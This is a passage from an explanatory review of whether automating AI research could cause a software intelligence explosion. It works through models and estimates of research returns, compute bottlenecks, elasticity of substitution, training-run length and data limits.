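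Returns on curve B shrink gradually all the way along, so the curve doesn't rely on the kind of coincidence that step 4 rules out. Step 4 is a good objection to a curve that rises steeply and then goes flat exactly at NormalCorp's level, where companies are now, but it can't be used to choose between A and B.

A large slowdown at SlowCorp doesn't guarantee a large speedup at AutomatedCorp. A third curve, pace = 1 ÷ (0.18/L + 0.82), also falls to a tenth when labour falls to a fiftieth, yet never rises above 1.22. On this curve, doubling a company's labour makes research only 10% faster, which is hard to reconcile with the very high salaries that AI companies pay their best researchers. Someone who expects almost nothing from AutomatedCorp has to believe, roughly, that researchers were scarce until recently and are now close to plentiful. That is possible, but it needs evidence beyond intuitions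 about SlowCorp.

Measuring the effect of small changes in labour could rule out the third curve but would barely distinguish between curves A and B. Near NormalCorp's level, 1% more labour speeds up research by about 0.6% on curve A, 0.5% on curve B and 0.18% on the third. METR (2026) made a small-scale measurement of this kind using a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. This estimate covers only one task and doesn't show what a hundred times as much labour would achieve.

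Trammell proposes testing larger increases by giving bigger and bigger groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time. Researchers could then see when additional agents start duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests randomising computing budgets. A laboratory could cut some teams' chips a thousandfold, leaving each researcher with two or three H100s. That is close to AutomatedCorp's one per researcher, but the human teams would not have AutomatedCorp's 50 years to think about what to run on them.

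## Would automated research keep accelerating or fade?

A laboratory that hands its research over to AI speeds up at once, but how long the takeoff lasts also depends on whether better software expands the AI workforce faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. If it does, each advance comes sooner than the last. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows again, perhaps after a very fast start.

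Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates both outcomes with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Progress fades if the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, because two AIs need three months to write 6 papers and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18.

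Now suppose the number of papers needed per doubling rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

### The standard model

Economists describe the same contest with an equation, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also used for technology as a whole:

growth rate of A = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

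Here A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort and a is a constant. As before, λ measures how much extra parallel researchers help, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies. The equation then becomes:

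growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. Put another way, it speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1.

Each time efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too. If λ is 0.6, this makes research 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as fast. If β is 0.75, the same doubling makes further progress 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as hard, so growth slows by about 10%. If β is 0.5, further progress becomes only about 1.41 times as hard, and growth speeds up by about 7%. The table assumes the first doubling takes two months.

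| β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 33 months | 94 months | No end date |
| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 20 months | 20 months | No end date |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 15 months | 7.5 months | Done within 30 months of the start |
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 9 months | 5 weeks | Done within 11 months of the start |

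Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress through those ten doublings is only about twice as fast with an r of 1.2 as with an r of 0.8, even though it accelerates toward infinity at 1.2 and fades at 0.8. The gap becomes much larger over the next ten doublings. For a takeoff that needs only a thousandfold gain, how long the first doubling takes matters about as much as whether r is above 1.

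Research progress can stay fast for a while even as it slows. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. That may be close to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems before automation, including gains from new chips and higher spending.

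The infinities in the table are a sign that the equation eventually stops being true. It lets software improve forever, but no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist. As software nears the hardware's limit, further gains must become harder to find, and r must eventually fall to zero. The equation can at most describe the period before that.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

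Nobody can observe β directly. Researchers infer it from how much effort a field has needed to keep progressing. If progress is steady while the number of researchers grows, the extra researchers must be just making up for the extra difficulty. In the equation, that means λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A, which gives:

r = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

This means that r can come straight from two growth rates, without separate values for λ and β.

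The best-known evidence that research gets harder over time comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They found that research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, had fallen in almost every field they examined. For decades the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but maintaining that pace came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

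Chips are still an encouraging case for people who expect an intelligence explosion, even though ideas for better chips got harder to find. An 18-fold increase in researchers is slightly more than four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, transistor density doubled about 20 times, or about five times for each doubling of researchers, which makes r about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though these may be somewhat too high.

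For technology as a whole, r looks much lower. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, research effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%, which gives an r of about 0.3. If AI software behaved like the average technology, automated research would fade quickly.

### Estimates for AI software

For AI and related software, most estimates lie between these extremes. Forethought collects several, mostly from Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds newer ones, including the figure for language models.

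| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 | – |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | – |

Some of these figures are rough. The last one, 4, is the ratio of two growth rates. A study of many kinds of algorithm found a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. But most programmers never try to improve a basic algorithm, and Forethought advises treating the result with great caution.

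Counting researchers is a problem for the AI estimates too. The true r is lower than estimated if a field attracts better people over time, because its research effort then grows faster than its headcount, and higher if it attracts worse ones. The computer vision data also measure how efficiently developers can train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can operate them.

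The hardest problem with these estimates is that chips became more plentiful throughout the period, so some of the software progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Forethought puts r at roughly 1 to 4 under past conditions, after allowing for gains that the data miss, such as new abilities and improvements made after training. With hardware fixed, its best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2.

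### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate and adjust it step by step for a company whose AI has just taken over all its research.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also produces more capable AI (×2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training (×1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
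| Researchers no longer get a larger scale of hardware with fresh, easy ideas to find (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Some of the easier ideas will be gone by the time AI takes over (−0.5) | 1.2 |

The adjustments are larger than the distance between 1.2 and the threshold, so small changes in judgement can decide the result. To get the factor of 2, Davidson and Houlden asked how many doublings of the workforce would be as useful as training a model with twice the effective compute. Small machine learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. If every other adjustment stays in proportion, r is almost exactly 1 with the first figure and 1.5 with the second.

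Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. That probability depends mostly on how they chose the range, because few of the adjustments are based on direct measurements of AI research.

Their r is also defined slightly differently from the simple model's. They treat research as a mixture of labour and experiments in which only labour grows, so doubling the workforce raises the pace by 2^0.3 instead of 2^0.6. Their central values are 0.3 for this combined exponent and 0.25 for β. The ratio, r, is still 1.2, but progress accelerates less. If the first doubling took two months, all the later ones together would take 59 months instead of 30. An estimate of r alone is therefore enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly.

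### How far software could improve

The distance to the limits matters because Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as progress approaches them. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. If r starts at 2.4, progress keeps accelerating for more than half the distance.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance by comparing AI with the human brain. By one estimate, a person's learning from birth to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ calculations. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸. If that AI also matches a human expert when it runs on similar computing power, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range from a hundred to a million times.

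The brain is probably far from the limit as well. Davidson and Houlden list several ways a learning system might do better, with a guess at what each is worth:

- More data: people die before they have seen nearly as much as a brain-sized AI model would ideally learn from (10 to 100,000 times).
- Better teaching material, including examples of work by AI that is already superhuman (3 to 300 times).
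- Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant regions (3 to 100 times).
- Direct sharing of information between copies, which don't have to put everything into words (3 to 10 times).

With a few smaller items included, the guesses multiply to 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten needed to match the brain gives 6 to 16 in total. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so that would be like 6 to 16 more years of AI progress at the recent pace.

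This is the weakest part of the model, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. The largest measured gain they cite is a 100-fold fall over three years in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, and they extrapolate to gains at least ten thousand times larger. But their comparison with the brain gives good reason to think the limit is more than slightly above human level, since evolution had to work with slow cells, short lives and a small genome.

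### How much progress in one year?

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after a company automates its research. They start from a cautious estimate of the initial speed-up, 2 to 32 times with a median of 8. Most of the methods they considered gave higher numbers. Surveyed researchers gave answers that implied a speed-up of 10 times when asked about the total effect and 28 times when asked about each source of gain separately. A simple economic formula gave 15 times.

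Each simulation draws a different combination of speed-up, r, distance to the limits and loss from parallel work. The results are measured in years of total AI progress at the recent pace, even though the simulated company gets no new chips. Software has supplied about half of past progress, so "three years of progress in one" requires six years' worth of software gains.

| AI progress from software alone | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
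|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In this case, progress would start from AI that already matches the best human researchers.

In the central case, acceleration contributes little to this result. A steady eightfold speed-up of software would by itself bring four years' worth of overall progress in the first year. With median values, the model's equations give only slightly more, because the pace rises by about a third during the first five months and then falls as r drops below 1. Most of the progress comes from the initial speed-up, so a sceptic who accepts a speed-up of 8 but thinks research will fade should still accept most of the result. Acceleration matters much more in the extreme cases.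 Ten years of progress in one year requires both that the limits on software are distant and that r stays high until software is close to them.

Two variations give similar answers. In one, the company spends some of its software gains on shorter training runs. In the other, AI takes over research gradually and uses up easy ideas along the way. The model leaves out growth in computing power, which makes it conservative. It also assumes that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as in the past, which could make it overestimate progress.

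Making thirty years of progress in one year would require efficiency to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude, far beyond even the most generous limit, unless AI discovered a fundamentally new way to make progress. In the model, a takeoff faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027* has about a 20% chance.

### AI must get cheaper and also take over more tasks

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, shares Davidson's doubt that any number of average researchers could replace a genius. The standard model implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

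Tadepalli divides research into tasks instead. AI can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. The condition that r must exceed 1 then splits into two, and an explosion requires both:

- Efficiency: the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply must grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research.
- Capability: AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold up the rest.

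Lower running costs and the ability to do more tasks can't substitute for each other. If AI gets a million times cheaper to run but people still have to choose every experiment, research soon moves only as fast as they can choose. If AI learns to do every task but never gets cheaper to run, the workforce stays the same size while the problems get harder.

For efficiency, Tadepalli mainly uses the fall in the computing power that models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with other estimates, this suggests that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of nearly 2.4 a year. Growth of 2.5-fold is 0.92 on a logarithmic scale and growth of nearly 2.4-fold is 0.86, so his efficiency return is:

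0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if AI has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the variation in length among METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed people. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

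Tadepalli's uncertainty ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. He drew 200,000 combinations of inputs. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of them, and only capability did in 37%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how far published estimates differ.

Although the capability condition is important in the theory, adding it to the efficiency condition only lowers the share of draws that pass the threshold from 56% to 49%. But Tadepalli's evidence for rapid capability growth comes from 96 tasks with measured completion times. A task such as deciding which research direction deserves a year's work may be hard for AI for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes. If many research tasks are like that, the capability return could be much lower than 3.45.

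His more useful finding is that the rate of efficiency progress is the most important input to measure. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did.

Trammell adds that coordination limits how many researchers can do useful work at once. If, as tools improve, that limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or growth may settle at a higher but constant rate.

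The effect could be large. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, but the number of copies that can usefully work together rises only with the square root of efficiency. Doubling efficiency then adds 41% to the useful workforce instead of 100%, so the effective r is 0.6 instead of 1.2. Nobody has measured how fast the limit would rise. Trammell also notes that AI could get around the limit by becoming more intelligent or developing more varied ways of thinking.

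### Faster and faster, but not to infinity

In the standard model, progress that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity in a finite time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI speeds up its own progress without additional people or computing power. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" in a stricter sense, to mean that capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

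Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the stricter kind is much harder to get. His argument depends on generation time, which is the time from when an AI starts designing a better system to when that system starts work on the next one. The equation treats this time as zero, but a company has to write code, test it and perhaps train a new model.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example of a loop that does reach infinity. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. Each later round then takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if every round takes at least a week, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and AI can't reach infinity in that time however much each round achieves.

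A minimum generation time matters less in practice than in the mathematics. If each round in the earlier case with an r of 2 doubles efficiency and takes at least a week, the limit starts to matter after about nine and a half months, when software is already 2,000 times as efficient. Over the next five weeks, software would double in efficiency five more times, becoming another 32 times as efficient, instead of doubling infinitely many times as it would without the limit.

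Growth can keep accelerating with a fixed generation time if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. In one of Ord's examples, AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would speed up forever but never become infinite. So even strong evidence of accelerating progress wouldn't show that the most extreme kind of explosion was under way.

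Ord thinks growth would most plausibly speed up from its human-driven rate as AI shortens the loop, settle at a much faster rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and then slow as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling might be well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because AI lacks training data for skills that nobody has written down. Ord doesn't estimate how short the loop could become or where the ceiling lies, so his paper is more informative about the shape of a takeoff than its length.

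Ord also defines r differently from the standard model, as 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the threshold is the same. But if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1 by Ord's definition and 1.2 in the standard model.

### From efficiency to ability

All these models need some way to convert effective compute into AI capability. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that capabilities could grow as fast as effective compute. But if each fixed step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth in effective compute each year brings only one step a year.

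Measuring ability on a logarithmic scale weakens the case for a fast takeoff less than it seems to, because it makes the numbers smaller but doesn't change the threshold for acceleration, which is an r of 1. Suppose each step in ability takes a tenfold gain in efficiency. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes two months, the first step takes 6.1 months, the second 4.9 and the third 3.9. The steps keep getting shorter as long as r stays above 1. If r is 1, they all take the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

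Some measures give a false impression of an explosion. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could go to infinity just because AI stopped making mistakes on the kind of task in the test. The same AI might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas. Similarly, an efficiency explosion could produce a vast number of AI researchers who all lack some ability that superintelligence requires.

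Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to slow any runaway growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody yet knows at what point the slowdown would begin.

### Other feedback loops

AI progress could accelerate even with a software r below 1, because AI can also improve chips, build factories and earn money for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these connections together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for further research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop would alone.

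The size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip power. Suppose AI does all the research on both, with an r of 0.8 for software and 0.3 for chips. Either loop would fade by itself. But an improvement in either technology also provides more AI researchers to work on the other, so the two r values add up to 1.1 and progress accelerates.

In the working paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this, as long as AI takes them over quickly enough. This requirement is close to Tadepalli's capability condition.

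Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops have the better odds but are slower to start, since they depend on new hardware. If the software loop fades, AI progress could slow for a few years and then speed up again as the new hardware arrives.

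## How far do computing power, training time and data hold extra researchers back?

A laboratory with a million AI researchers still has to test their ideas. Researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it, which requires chips. Some tests also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a company adds researchers without adding chips, each new researcher helps less than the last, and at some point the pace of research may stop rising.

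### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the simplest version of this limit in 1967, for computers with many processors. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives Amdahl's law as:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that extra processors can speed up, and N is how many times faster that share goes.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and coding and 10 waiting for a training run. Researchers who work 30 times as fast finish their part in 3 days, so the project takes 13 days, which is 7.7 times as fast. Infinitely fast researchers would still wait 10 days for the training run, so a project can't go more than 10 times as fast if 10% of its original time can't be shortened.

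Liang applies the law to people who direct AI agents, where the slow part is the decisions that only a person can make. That limit disappears once AI does a researcher's whole job, but the AI still has to wait for experiments.

Gustafson's law, a later and more hopeful rule, is that extra processors can take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. During the 10-day wait, AI researchers could prepare a hundred other projects, but they would need chips to run those too.

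Amdahl's law holds for any fixed plan of work, but researchers can change the plan, perhaps by finding a one-day test that answers the same question as the 10-day run. Most of the debate is about how much they could speed up research this way.

### Trading researchers for chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. A common formula combines research labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K), both measured relative to their starting levels:

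pace = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), and the two halves in the formula give labour and computing power equal shares. Setting ρ to −0.2 and holding computing power fixed gives curve B in the SlowCorp example, which never rose above 32. For any elasticity below 1, ρ is negative and the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, which has no ceiling.

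| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Small differences in elasticity matter more as labour grows. With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives almost the same pace as one of 1. But even unlimited labour can reach the multiplier of 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman AI researcher only if the elasticity is above 0.82. Reaching their multipliers of 250 and 2,000 requires elasticities above 0.89 and 0.92 respectively.

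Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that an elasticity that low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought calculates that it would cap software progress at about six times its present pace. Estimates of the elasticity from across the economy imply caps of roughly 2 to 100 times the present pace.

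Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists typically estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a takeoff could multiply labour by many factors of ten. The estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days.

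He also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, given all that unlimited researchers could do to save computing power. That argument is weaker, because the dispute is about how much they could save. He thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

Even without a ceiling, a shortage of chips slows research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. With that share and an elasticity of 1, a thousand times the labour makes research only 10 times as fast. The same assumptions also cut r, the returns to research, to a third. The central estimates of r for computer vision, language models and game-playing AI then fall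 from between 1.4 and 1.9 to about 0.5 or 0.6, too low for progress to keep accelerating.

This cut assumes that better software doesn't reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Davidson argues that it does, because if AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, and neither limits the other. But if experiments have to grow in size along with the best models, the company can't run any more of them than before.

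### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace computing power and that limited computing power would put no ceiling on what extra researchers could achieve.

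Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest training runs, instead of raw computing power. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

The results differ because calculations got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold but the largest models need 100 times as many calculations, a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. They were switching to a cheaper input if computing power is counted in calculations, but paying more and more for something they couldn't replace if it is counted in experiments.

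The data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments for the whole period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote in 2026, cites another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The 2026 paper calls their 2025 findings inconclusive.

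Davidson argues against the lower figure. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress didn't slow down. This makes an elasticity of zero hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out 0.8, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

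### What AI researchers expect

Kokotajlo and Lifland based one of their multipliers on interviews with five AI researchers, who imagined 30 copies of each employee working 30 times as fast. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives their individual answers from March 2024. The imagined copies are as skilled as the originals and have their own chips, so the company has 900 times as much labour while computing power for research keeps growing at its usual rate.

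The table shows how many times faster each researcher expected all AI progress to go, followed by the gains from particular improvements. These gains are for the experimental part of a project, except that most of the researchers' figures for better allocation of staff and chips cover the whole project.

| Researcher | All AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Better allocation |
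|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 2.5–10 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster | Little |
| 5 | 3–10 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. They disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress to go 10 times as fast, but ten years of progress to go only about 3 times as fast. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speedups over longer periods.

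The individual gains overlap too much to be multiplied together. Multiplying Researcher 3's figures gives between 400 and 20,000, but the same researcher expected AI progress to go only 20 times as fast.

Forethought summarises the answers as a speedup in overall progress of 2 to 20 times. If software normally supplies half of all progress, software progress would have to be 3 to 39 times as fast. With equal shares, 900 times the labour makes software progress 3 times as fast if the elasticity is about 0.6, and 39 times as fast if it is slightly above 1. These elasticities fall on either side of 1, so the five people interviewed, who all work in the field, disagree about whether there is a ceiling at all. The interviewers found them through their own contacts and thought they represented people who expect fast progress.

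### Getting more from each experiment

AI researchers with time to spare could check every experiment for errors before it ran. The interviewees estimated the gain at anywhere from 5% to a factor of five. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, tends to have more bugs than other work and would benefit more. Large training runs would gain little, because companies find most bugs in small tests first. Avoiding badly conceived questions might save more than avoiding coding errors, since researchers may learn nothing useful even from an experiment that runs perfectly.

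Choosing better experiments could stretch computing power further, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how far AI models' choices already stretch it. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. The model had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 chip for each of eight research tasks, such as selecting training data. Human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

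In the production function, a gain like this acts as extra computing power, so it would raise a ceiling of 4 to about 9. The leading models' efficiency had also doubled every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, its estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation.

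There are good reasons for caution. The models' final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months. The tasks were small and had quick, reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also found no newly invented component in 540 of the models' final submissions. The human experts invented none either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the limits of AI.

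Smaller experiments offer perhaps the largest savings, with estimates from 5% to a factor of ten, but some methods work only in large models. One interviewee said that training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a similar result for the main stage of training, where algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Researchers limited to small experiments would miss some of the best ideas, though they could still discard bad ones.

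Laboratories could also use their chips better. If a program already achieves half of a chip's theoretical speed, perfect code can only double the program's speed. Better methods could yield larger gains. Researcher 2 thought that improvements in numerical precision, model design, data selection and training algorithms could each double the speed of experiments. If these gains combined perfectly, experiments would run 16 times faster, but people would need computing power to test the improvements.

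AI systems that do research also need chips to run. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Some work, such as finding better prompts and tools for existing models, needs few experiments. One interviewee said a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to a particular use) more than a shortage of chips does. A laboratory with unlimited researchers would probably shift towards such work, so measurements of how companies do research now may understate what it could achieve.

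### Steps that have to wait

No company could have enough chips to avoid waiting by trying everything at once. Trammell, of Epoch AI, gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Even if each parameter could take only two values, storing every possible version of the model would need a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. So researchers have to choose what to try next based on what they've learned so far.

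Each experiment also contains calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish, so more chips allow more experiments but don't necessarily make any of them faster. Coordination is a separate problem, which better tools, such as Anthropic's system for teams of agents, could ease. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, but not to remove it as a limit.

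He compares AI copies, which share the same biases, to a physics department staffed by copies of one person, and says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Training runs cause the longest waits. If every new generation of AI needed a three-month run, a laboratory could complete only four generations a year, and a one-month takeoff would end before the first run finished.

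But a laboratory can use part of each software gain to shorten the next training run, and Forethought suggests that it could keep doing so. Suppose the first run takes 90 days and researchers make training ten times as efficient before each later one. They could make each run half as long as the last and use the remaining factor of 5 to improve the model. The runs would take 90 days, 45, 22.5 and so on, for a total of no more than 180. Some calculations must be done one after another, so the runs would eventually stop getting shorter unless chips got faster or a new method needed fewer steps.

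A company can also keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again from scratch. *Athanor* (2026) describes four AI agents that did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small, partly trained language model. In 104 hours, and for about $12,000, they made it as good as the finished version its developer had released. Their version scored 67.3 against the developer's 66.5 on the tests the agents used during development, and 48.2 against 47.9 on separate tests.

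This shows that AI can improve a model in days without retraining it from scratch. But the agents matched an existing product by recombining known methods, and they settled on one recipe early. Going far beyond the best models might still take a new main training run, particularly if the improvement changes the model's basic design.

### Learning where answers are hard to check

AI can produce its own training data when a computer can check the answers. A model can write a million mathematics problems, and its successor can be trained on the ones with verified solutions. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes the dispute over whether this would work for tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

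Davidson thinks automated researchers would mostly overcome a shortage of data by finding more efficient ways for AI to learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed vastly more data to train its self-driving cars. A much more efficient way of learning must therefore be possible, and he expects automated researchers to find it quickly. An AI that could rapidly learn law, games and drug discovery from digital material would probably need only a little real-world data to learn other skills.

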